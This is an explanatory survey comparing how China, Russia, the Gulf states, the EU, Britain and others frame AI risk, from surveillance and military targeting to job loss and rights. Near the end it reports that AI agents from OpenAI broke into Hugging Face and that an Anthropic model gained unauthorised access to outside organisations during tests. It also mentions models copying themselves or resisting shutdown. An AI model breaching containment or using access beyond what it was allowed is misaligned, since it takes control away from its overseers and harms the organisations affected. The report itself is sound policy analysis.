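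Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group emphasises China's standing abroad. She argues that decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that those models are near the frontier, she says, leaders who want global influence have to show that they share international concerns. In line with this view, Xi spoke at a diplomatic event, where he also promoted the new World AI Cooperation Organization. However, the English summary of his speech left out its clearest sentence on safety, which would be surprising if the speech were meant mainly to impress foreigners on that subject. Lu's explanation also fits less well with Qing, who was writing in Chinese for Party readers, and with TC260, which described AI seizing control as early as 2024.

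Binding rules are a better guide to officials' priorities than speeches. TC260 drafted a plan for AI safety standards within four months of its first framework, and by October 2025 it had finished some of the standards, which covered labelling AI-generated content. A compulsory test of whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown would be much stronger evidence of concern about misalignment. For now, the most plausible conclusion is that this concern is real but ranks below economic growth and political order.

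Culture is an unlikely reason for the change in tone. Chinese values cannot have changed much between 2024 and 2026, whereas AI models, security incidents and China's position in the industry all did. Qing partly attributes countries' disagreements about rules to culture, contrasting individual rights in the West with a balance between individual and public interests in developing countries, but also lists political systems and stages of development as factors.

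### Official alarm and public optimism

Most of the surveys that found Chinese people hopeful about AI date from 2025, before Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay, so they don't show that the public has heard the newer warnings and stayed calm.

Many people may not have heard about AI's dangers. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) presented the new framework as giving equal weight to development and safety, and described ways to make risks visible and manageable. Neither that report nor Xinhua's official announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentioned recursive self-improvement, although TC260 had put it in the framework's preface. Censorship of some complaints about AI may also keep people from hearing about its dangers.

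People who do hear the warnings may find them reassuring, especially if they trust the government, because officials nearly always add that the state will keep AI under control. These texts also tend to place the worst dangers in the future or in American laboratories, while people already benefit from AI in their homes.

Job losses are harder to treat as remote. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260's 2025 framework predicted a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. Workers replaced by AI agents will know about this risk whether or not they read Party journals, and a promise to keep the agents under human control does not address it.

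## National AI strategies in Russia, the Gulf and the wider Middle East

Russian and Gulf leaders want AI as much as Chinese leaders do, but they put different dangers first. Vladimir Putin warns mainly about depending on foreign models, while ministers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) warn about adopting AI too slowly. Elsewhere in the Middle East, many critics worry most about armies using AI to choose whom to bomb, as the Israeli military reportedly did in Gaza.

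### Finding a future in a strategy document

A national AI strategy usually contains targets and budgets, but it also describes the country that its authors expect AI to create. Scholars call this a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision, backed by institutions, of the society that a technology is supposed to bring about. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009, when they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials treated nuclear power as a dangerous force that a responsible state had to contain, while South Korean officials saw it as a way to develop the nation.

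*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which applies the idea to AI companies, stresses that an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live as well as a forecast, so it lends moral authority to whoever is building that future. It also makes a choice look like a necessity. An imaginary has to be expressed publicly, through speeches, laws and annual conferences, so a minister's private hopes don't count.

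Researchers find these features by close reading. They ask what a document treats as certain, which national problems AI will supposedly solve, who has to act and which options are never mentioned. For example, a health ministry might write that AI will transform every clinic by 2030. That wording presents a spending decision as a fact about the future and omits the possibility that a clinic would rather hire nurses. *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds the basic question of which systems the writers mean, since one official may be thinking of translation software and another of superintelligence.

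Bareis and Katzenbach's *Talking AI into Being* studies policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments argued in much the same way that AI was inevitable and would be hugely disruptive, though nobody knew exactly how, and that national leaders therefore had to step in and choose their country's path.

According to Futures Garden's summary, *Comparison of national AI strategies*, the American strategy left out ethics. China's was the most detailed and described its goals as future achievements, while the French and American strategies described theirs as ambitions. Chinese planners also expected AI to solve almost all of the country's problems. French leaders promised AI for humanity, and German leaders wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a mark of quality.

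National AI strategies can help bring about the futures they describe, an effect Bareis and Katzenbach call "performative lock-in". A government that believes AI is inevitable spends heavily on it, and the spending makes AI harder to avoid. But HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, notes that many strategies have grand ambitions and few details on how to achieve them.

Bareis and Katzenbach attribute the national differences to culture, politics and economics, but their comparison of four countries cannot separate the effects of the three. American policy since their study suggests that politics matters a good deal. President Biden issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, though American culture cannot have changed much in those 15 months.

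Later comparisons also found similarities between national strategies. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) describes a study by Roxana Radu of 12 strategies published between 2016 and 2019, including the UAE's, which found that governments preferred to combine political will and public money with the interests of industry. Paltieli's *The political imaginary of National AI Strategies* found that democratic governments presented AI as a way to overcome democracies' current difficulties. In *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI*, Katzenbach told Nova (2019) that visions of AI as a public good were missing.

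### Russia's fear of foreign models

In September 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In the same talk he said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that if Russia led it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. The first remark nevertheless became famous as a kind of threat.

Russia adopted its first national AI strategy in October 2019, covering the period to 2030. Its principles included human rights and safety as well as technological sovereignty, but its main aim was to make Russia a leader in AI. According to HSE University in Moscow, deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko later said this meant leading in the widespread use of AI as well as its creation. The danger Putin described at this stage was falling behind. In TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype*, a state news agency report from December 2020,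 he recalled that history had swept away companies and countries that "slept through" a technological breakthrough.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions restricted its access to advanced chips, and many foreign companies left. Putin's warnings then turned to Western AI models. At AI Journey, an annual conference in Moscow, he called them "xenophobic" and said they were cancelling Russian culture, as Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023) reports. He wanted models rooted in Russia's traditional culture. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* adds that he promised a much more ambitious strategy.

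Western models may well reflect some countries' values more than others', but "xenophobic" is a stronger charge because it implies hostility. The revised strategy, which Putin approved in February 2024, also included a more practical complaint, that "unfriendly" states were restricting Russia's access to AI technology.

By November 2025 Putin was saying that language models could shape people's worldviews and so the outlook of entire countries, as TASS reported in *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. He called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian models, according to *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025).

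SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity news site, reports that in July 2026 Putin signed a law to support AI that introduced the categories of "sovereign" and "national" large foundation models. The law's principles include technological independence and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. Putin had approved an official list of those values by decree in 2022, so their inclusion in the law is good evidence of state policy but not of what most Russians believe.

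Putin returned to these themes at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı* reports that he said Russia must not be in a position where someone presses a button and everything stops working. He added that this had happened to Russia before. He argued that a model trained on foreign values shapes the thinking of millions of people without their noticing. According to the business newspaper Kommersant, he asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training Russian models and presented this as a matter of the sovereignty of "our thinking".

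The state agency RIA Novosti reported that he also wanted Russia to control the *bezopasnost*, quality and behaviour of its own foundation models. The Russian word can mean safety, security or both, and the one-sentence report does not make clear which he meant.

News outlets gave different accounts of whether Putin still thought the leader in AI would rule the world. The Russian site Infox reported that he had repeated the prediction and said he had first made it ten years earlier. Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, reported that he recalled the prediction and then said the situation had changed radically, because having the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority. The accounts can both be accurate if Putin repeated the line before qualifying it. Someone who read only Infox would have missed the qualification, which suits a country that is not at the frontier of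 AI.

A country under sanctions has reason to fear dependence on foreign technology. Sber, the state-controlled bank that hosts AI Journey and makes the Russian language model GigaChat, also has a commercial interest in that fear. The Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) describes Putin touring an exhibition there with Sber's chief executive and seeing the bank's products. In 2026 Putin called for all mobile operating systems to let users choose among AI models, including Russian ones. Sber would probably gain from this, though that does not make the fear insincere.

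### What Putin leaves out

At the 2026 conference, Putin described AI agents as a powerful tool that people could use to create or to do harm, including in war, according to the Russian site Life.ru. He said incidents involving AI had multiplied around the world. He warned that AI with unrestricted access to information systems could greatly amplify human error and malice.

In each of these cases, a person is at fault. In the reports, he does not discuss agents that pursue goals their operators never gave them, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only months earlier. He proposed better cybersecurity and laws. He also warned against excessive bans and attempts to block the technology, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

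Other prominent Russians disagree about the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2026 the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences told the state outlet Sputnik that people would find AI increasingly hard to control and should give the task to another AI model. In December Alexander Kugaevskikh of ITMO University in St Petersburg told RT, another state outlet, that leading developers' fears had no serious basis. According to Lenta.ru, he argued that even if neural networks' decisions became too complex for people to follow, that would not amount to losing control of the networks' behaviour.

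Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that fears about AI were real but that the prospect of it destroying humanity was vague. According to an earlier Lenta.ru report, he thought AI could destroy nuclear power stations and disrupt transport and factories. He wrote that countries should agree on how to use AI but that corporations would not let them, so people could only hope that AI would take pity on its parents. His sarcasm makes it hard to tell how worried he is.

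Headlines can also make an official look more confident than he is. In August 2026 RIA Novosti announced that Putin had never feared threats from AI, after he joked to a student in Novosibirsk that he had never been afraid of anything. Putin had asked the student what threats AI might pose, and the student had told him he had nothing to fear. The question suggests that Putin has at least some interest in the subject.

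In his speeches, Putin presents job losses from AI mostly as part of a solution to Russia's shrinking workforce and shortage of workers. He said in November that AI agents were starting to replace junior staff and would replace middle-ranking staff in the foreseeable future. Demography explains his attitude more simply than Russian culture does.

Surveillance by the Russian state is a more telling omission. At the Valdai Discussion Club, a foreign policy forum, Putin warned in October 2026 of a "digital totalitarianism" in which algorithms would strip people of their individuality. SecurityLab's account does not identify who would set them up. Moscow's police already use facial recognition. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the city's metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and officers detained him days later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had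 used facial recognition to find him and ruled that Russia had violated his rights. The Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda has campaigned against the technology for years.

Independent criticism has difficulty reaching Russians. Meduza publishes from Latvia, and the Russian authorities declared it an "undesirable" organisation in 2023, which exposes people who work with it to prosecution. Public opinion is also harder to judge from international polls, because the Pew Research Center's 25-country survey did not include Russia. The 2024 strategy gives one figure for public opinion, trust in AI, which it put at 55% in 2022 and aims to raise to 80% by 2030. Because the government has set a target for trust, it has a reason to want favourable answers, so an independent measurement would be more convincing.

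### The UAE and the printing press

The UAE's rulers have long prepared for the end of oil. In 2015 Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, said that when the country shipped its last barrel, perhaps in 50 years, it would celebrate if it had invested well. AI soon became a large part of their preparations. In October 2017 the government announced an AI strategy and appointed Omar Al Olama as the world's first minister for AI.

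Al Olama often illustrates the danger of delay with a story about the printing press. At a *Fortune* conference in Abu Dhabi in 2023, he said the Middle East fell behind because its rulers banned printing in 1515, when calligraphers feared for their jobs and the sultan's advisers worried about false information. In his account, the region went without the technology for some 200 years, and the lesson is that governments should not overregulate AI. The story is clever because he blames the region's decline on the same two worries that people raise about AI today.

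Historians are less sure that there was a ban. Kathryn Schwartz argues in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that the evidence for one is thin and comes largely from European writers. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s, although Ottoman Turkish books in Arabic script were not printed there until the 1720s. Printing in that script spread slowly, but this may have been because readers and scribes were content with manuscripts. If so, the episode gives little support to arguments against regulation.

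The UAE's most visible investment is in computing. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI is a partner in the first gigawatt. The campus would make the UAE somewhat less dependent on oil buyers but more dependent on American chips, which the US government can block from export.

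Arabic models are similarly limited by a shortage of good Arabic text. G42 and its partners released Jais, an Arabic and English model, in 2023. To make up for the shortage, they trained it on more than twice as much English text and computer code as Arabic, hoping that what it learned from English would improve its Arabic.

Critics of the UAE's plans are more concerned about what the state does with data. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that American officials believed ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a government spying tool. Its founders denied this. Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist and a target of spyware, has been in prison since 2017. Al Olama's story about the printing press does not address this risk, because a country can adopt a technology quickly and still use it to watch its critics.

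Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the UAE's population, and their right to stay usually depends on having a job. An Indian clerk in Dubai who loses work to a chatbot may have to go home, and would then not appear in Emirati unemployment figures. This makes the social harm from automation easier for the government to ignore, and may help to explain why its leaders talk so much more about missing AI's benefits than about job losses.

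### Saudi Arabia's plan for data

Saudi officials also compare data to oil, but AI entered their plans through Vision 2030, the programme of economic and social change that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in 2016. The Saudi Data and AI Authority counts 66 of the programme's 96 goals as related to data and AI. Its 2020 strategy aimed to put the kingdom among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, train 20,000 specialists and attract about $20 billion of investment.

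In May 2025 the Saudi crown prince launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It planned nearly two gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030. Humain also offers a chatbot built on ALLaM, an Arabic model from the Saudi data authority, and advertises the chatbot's knowledge of Islamic and Middle Eastern culture. Putin makes a similar cultural argument for Russian models, but Humain uses it to sell a product to Arabic speakers in many countries and says much less about foreign enemies.

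Saudi leaders have more reason than Emirati leaders to worry about employment. Saudi citizens made up about 58% of the country's population in the 2022 census, and many of them are young people whom the government wants to move into private companies. If AI replaces entry-level office workers, it could undermine one of Vision 2030's main aims.

Human Rights Watch reported in December 2024 that migrant workers on Saudi Arabia's giant construction projects faced unpaid wages, illegal recruitment fees and dangerous heat. Data centres also need construction workers, and a definition of AI risk that starts with the finished model omits the harms they may face.

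Public criticism can be dangerous. In 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at a British university, to 34 years in prison over her activity on Twitter. Later rulings shortened the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. Her posts were not about AI, but a Saudi engineer with doubts about state surveillance would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Gaza and the choice of targets

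In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published an investigation of an Israeli military system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. An earlier investigation by the same outlets had described the Gospel, a system that recommended buildings to bomb.

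The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It said analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions set by international law and the military's own rules.

Both sides describe humans checking the system's targets, and they disagree largely about whether those checks were thorough enough to matter. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 18 of those approvals would be errors unless the officer noticed them. A rule that humans must always make the final decision would not prevent this. It also would not be loss of control as AI researchers usually mean it, because the system could be doing roughly what its owners wanted.

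The reports gave critics in the region a concrete example of AI risk. Marwa Fatafta, who covers the Middle East for the digital rights group Access Now, and her colleague Daniel Leufer wrote in 2024 that Israel was automating human rights abuses, and blamed the companies that supplied the technology as well. In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, a Moroccan engineer at Microsoft, interrupted a company event to protest its work for the Israeli military. That September Microsoft stopped an Israeli intelligence unit from using some of its services, after journalists reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

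These are the views of campaigners and journalists, and they don't show how many people in Cairo or Amman think of Gaza when they hear about AI. The Gulf strategies don't show this either, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia published theirs before the war. The subject also matters outside the region. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in 2024 that no part of a life-and-death decision should be left to the cold calculation of algorithms.

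A country's position on military AI can also conflict with its leaders' warnings about AI. Putin lists military harm among the dangers of AI, yet Russia was one of only three countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024.

### Turkey and Iran

Turkey criticizes Israel's conduct in Gaza and is itself a major producer of military drones. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which the panel said could attack without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. As in the argument about Lavender, the two sides disagreed about how much of the decision a person had made.

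Turkey's national AI strategy for 2021 to 2025 focused mostly on growth, aiming to raise AI's contribution to GDP to 5% and employment in the field to 50,000 people. The authorities have acted faster on offensive speech. In July 2025 an Ankara court blocked some content from the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, after Grok generated insults about President Erdoğan.

Iranian officials have feared that safety rules would be used to exclude their country. Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, warned in August 2024 that powerful countries might create an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI and require others to ask its permission. OpenAI's leaders had proposed a similar agency a year earlier to protect against superintelligence. Iran's long conflict over its nuclear programme explains why the idea could seem threatening to Iranian officials.

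### Public belief behind official optimism

The public does not always share official enthusiasm for AI. Saudis were among the most fearful of AI in Dong, Conway and colleagues' 20-country survey, even though most Saudi employees in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey regularly used it at work.

Strategy documents are a poor source on this because officials write them for investors, foreign governments and their own ministries. *Who Can Change Course?* treats them as evidence of what institutions want, but requires separate evidence of how governments carry them out and whether the public can challenge them. Calling a vision a shared imaginary also requires evidence beyond these documents, because a state may fully support a vision that few people outside government believe in.

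As in China, people in Russia and the Gulf may hesitate to contradict the government in a poll. A list experiment would reduce that problem because nobody has to admit to a sensitive opinion. Researchers give half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I worry that the government will use AI to watch me." If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

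## AI risk in European law and public controversy

In the European Union (EU), politicians and lawyers usually describe AI risk as a threat to people's rights. They worry that a computer program will wrongly refuse someone a job, a loan or a benefit, and that the person will have no way to find out why. This concern is older than modern AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing decisions about people's behaviour on automated profiles of them. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone.

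The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, applies the same thinking to AI. In *Regulation is crucial for responsible AI*, its human rights commissioner lists discrimination, marginalisation and the impact on women among the major concerns. *Human rights oversight of artificial intelligence*, a speech from the same office, lists five worries, the fourth of which is handing decisions over to AI. The speaker calls this worry "somewhat more apocalyptic" and hopes that machines enslaving humans will remain science fiction.

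European politicians also see a commercial advantage in protecting rights. After the EU passed its AI Act, Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian politician who helped steer it through the European Parliament, urged Europe to export its rules "vigorously" to gain a competitive advantage, according to Engineers Ireland's *European leaders meet at TCD to come up with solutions*.

### The AI Act's risk tiers

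The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Companies mostly don't have to calculate this, because lawmakers have sorted uses of AI into risk tiers. The dates below follow the timeline in *AI Act* (2025), a guide from the European Parliament's research service.

| Tier | Example | What the law requires | Applies from |
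|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | An employer uses AI to infer from workers' faces or voices whether they are bored or angry | The employer must not do it, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| High risk | A public authority uses AI to decide who receives a welfare benefit | Risk management, good data, records and human oversight | December 2027 |
| Transparency risk | A customer talks to a chatbot | The customer must be able to tell that it is a machine | August 2026 |
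| Minimal or no risk | An email program filters spam | Nothing specific | – |

These tiers cover only some of the dangers that people call AI risk. The Act does not put a system in a higher tier because the company behind it pays data workers badly or raises the price of a hospital's chatbot. It has no category for job losses either, although it classifies AI for hiring or monitoring workers as high-risk. The Act also excludes military AI, so it would not apply to an army's targeting system.

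Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, based on a model's capabilities rather than its use. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Examples in the Act's preamble include models copying themselves and control problems when a model does not follow human intent. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 made loss of control one of four systemic risks that developers should examine, so EU policy addressed it well before any agent escaped from a test.

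### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known European case of harm from a government algorithm comes from the Netherlands. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. The model scored each claim, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International found that one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials did not know why a claim had scored highly.

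After a check, parents who had missed a signature or could not prove that they had paid their small share of the costs might have to return the whole year's benefit. Some owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused many of them a payment plan because they treated the mistakes as deliberate. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of them on low incomes or from migrant families. Some lost their homes or jobs.

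A parliamentary inquiry called the Dutch childcare benefits scandal an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020. Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, though he also led the next one. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory and unlawful use of nationality data, and the state promised each affected parent at least €30,000.

The algorithm was only part of the problem. It chose whom to check, but people wrote and enforced the all-or-nothing repayment rule. In 2014, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families only because they used the same childminding agency. Even if the model had scored citizens and foreigners identically, parents would still have gone into debt over a missing signature.

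The Commission had already put fundamental rights at the centre of a policy paper on AI in February 2020, so the scandal did not create the European focus on rights either. But it gave campaigners a case that any voter could understand, and Amnesty used it to demand compulsory human rights assessments before governments adopt such systems. The AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI, including public bodies, to carry out an assessment of this kind from December 2027, nearly seven years after the Dutch government fell. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still consulting on the assessment form in November 2026.

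### Why France reacted differently

France has a similar system, though no French government has lost power over it. Its family benefits agency has used risk scores since 2010 to choose which recipients to inspect. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the code and reported in 2023 that low income and living in a poor district raised a person's score. In October 2024 the group and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the practice.

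The Dutch government now keeps a public register of algorithms, and since 2023 the data protection authority has coordinated their supervision. French leaders have talked more about falling behind, and in December 2023 President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France had just joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young companies such as the French developer Mistral.

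France and the Netherlands are both rich, belong to the EU and have used algorithms to look for welfare fraud. The Netherlands had a parliamentary inquiry and thousands of identifiable victims, while France had a promising AI company. These facts explain the contrast between the two countries without a cultural difference, though two countries are too few to rule one out.

### What Europeans think of particular uses

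In a 2017 survey by Eurobarometer, the European Commission's polling programme, 35% of people in the EU were comfortable with the idea of a robot helping them at work, 26% with a robot performing surgery on them and 22% with riding in a driverless car. These answers predate ChatGPT and concern machines that could physically injure someone, so they are poor evidence of how people view chatbots or AI checks on benefit claims.

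In a spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey focused on work, more than 60% of respondents viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, but 84% thought workplace AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The second result is less striking than it looks, since few people would oppose careful management.

Some Europeans would accept uses of AI that rights groups would find alarming. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked people about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Across the European countries in the survey, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 56% of Dutch respondents were against. Most British and German respondents also opposed the idea, so the benefits scandal may not explain the Dutch result. Spanish support may reflect a low opinion of politicians more than confidence in machines.

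### Simplifying the Act

By 2025 the fear of falling behind had spread from French ministers to much of European business. That July, more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend key parts of the Act for two years. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had alarmed Brussels, also wanted to pause the high-risk rules. In November the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. More than 120 civil society groups had urged the Commission to stop, calling the plans a historic rollback of digital rights.

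The EU adopted the AI part of the package in mid-2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as benefits and hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

The practical case for delay was that the detailed technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. The bodies responsible for writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and according to the European Parliament, only one standard had appeared by October 2026. Critics of the Commission also see lobbying behind the delay. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence, accuses the Commission of joining with the technology industry to deregulate.

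People who consider the Act too strict were also disappointed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The EU postponed most of the demanding requirements but did not abolish them. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the EU also tightened the law in places, with new restrictions on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material.

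### Dependence on American technology

Europe's regulators are trying to control companies that Europe depends on. *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control* (2026) reports that an AI ethicist representing Humanists International told the European Commission in June 2026 that foreign ownership of AI infrastructure and data made Europeans economically and intellectually dependent. She proposed both a public AI trust and a stronger right to human review, treating independence and individual rights as parts of the same problem.

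The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has lowered her ambitions somewhat. In 2025 she called European AI essential to the continent's future independence. In September 2026 she said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it, and emphasised factories, hospitals and farms. The Commission still wants to triple the EU's computing capacity, but Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Soares and Jahangir that the EU had not managed to reduce its dependence in practice.

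Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface saw a problem with von der Leyen's approach. People who build frontier models also learn how to evaluate them, so if Europe gives up building such models, it may become less able to judge whether American ones are safe.

### Britain's early focus on frontier risk

Britain, which left the EU in 2020, put loss of control over AI near the top of its agenda three years before the EU did. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to a frontier AI taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, and hosted an international summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk and that he did not want to rush into regulation.

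More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, signed an open letter calling the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity. They objected that it focused on speculative dangers and left out the workers and communities that AI was already affecting.

Britain had its own algorithm scandal in August 2020. The pandemic had cancelled school-leaving exams, and a regulator's statistical model lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers in England had recommended. Students protested, and the government withdrew the results within days. Such a scandal therefore does not necessarily lead a government to define AI risk in terms of rights. Britain also had Google DeepMind in London, influential researchers who feared advanced AI, and a government looking for an international role outside the EU. These factors explain its choice better than any difference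 between British and Dutch values.

### AI agents that escaped from tests

EU officials paid much more attention to loss of control over AI after the summer of 2026. In February, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had said in India that AI governance should move beyond safety debates to access and practical results, according to Telecom Live's *Rules are necessary for AI, but they must support innovation*. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

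In September von der Leyen warned about self-improving models and said it was time to "pace the frontier". The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promised to bring the main frontier developers together to discuss how Europe could support the industry's own efforts to set that pace. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied the rhetoric of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Von der Leyen did cite AI companies' chief executives as her authority, which is awkward because the Commission regulates those companies.

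Since 2 August the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. A November notice from the European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, calls these events "loss-of-control incidents".

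The European Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, and fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any case may depend on an exemption for research. The AI Act generally does not cover testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks properly, but some lawyers doubt that the law extends that far. Virkkunen has said that existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the exemption applies, that view will be hard to defend, because an agent can do serious damage before its developer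 releases it.

Others want the EU to go further. In an open letter, several AI safety organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked European leaders to enforce the rules fully, if necessary by removing models from the market. They also want the EU to check developers' claims itself. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Risto Uuk, who writes the newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels lacked a credible plan for a system that nobody could show to be under human control.

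### Rights and loss of control together

European officials are adding loss of control over AI to their concerns while continuing to talk about rights. When the Commission first used its enforcement powers, it asked developers about copyright as well as safety, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Its scientific panel has begun work on loss of control, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers call for stronger testing of highly autonomous systems, protection of fundamental rights and less dependence on non-European companies in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

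The timing suggests that events caused the change. Two American companies lost control of their agents between Virkkunen's interview in February and her requests for information in October. Politicians may also have changed their views without the public doing the same. The YouGov survey that found continental Europeans fairly relaxed about AI dates from August 2025, a year before most of them could have heard of an escaped agent.

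Economic ambition could still limit how far the change goes. Virkkunen described the requests in Dublin on 14 October, the same day the city hosted an AI summit on European competitiveness. Officials could fine a company for poor containment and still promote its products to European hospitals. Closing the research exemption would show a stronger commitment, because it would also subject European developers' unfinished models to supervision.

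## Popular culture and public events in Japan and South Korea

Researchers have tested the usual cultural explanation for Japanese attitudes to robots and found limited support for it. According to this explanation, Shinto, Buddhism and friendly cartoon characters have led the Japanese to welcome robots, while Christianity and films like *The Terminator* have led Westerners to fear them. Lee and Sabanovic (2014) note that scholars have offered similar explanations for South Korea. In both countries, arguments over AI have had more to do with government plans and recent scandals than with religion or comics.

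### Shinto, Buddhism and Astro Boy

Writers on the subject usually describe Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, as a form of animism. They argue that if a rock or a tree can have a spirit, so can a robot. Buddhism supposedly also makes robots easier to accept because it draws no sharp line between humans and everything else. A Christian who believes that God made humans in his own image may see a humanlike machine as an attempt to take God's place.

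Japanese fiction is also said to portray robots more favorably than Western fiction does. Astro Boy, the robot hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in the early 1950s, fights crime and injustice. Western writers have imagined robot revolts since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" in the early 1920s.

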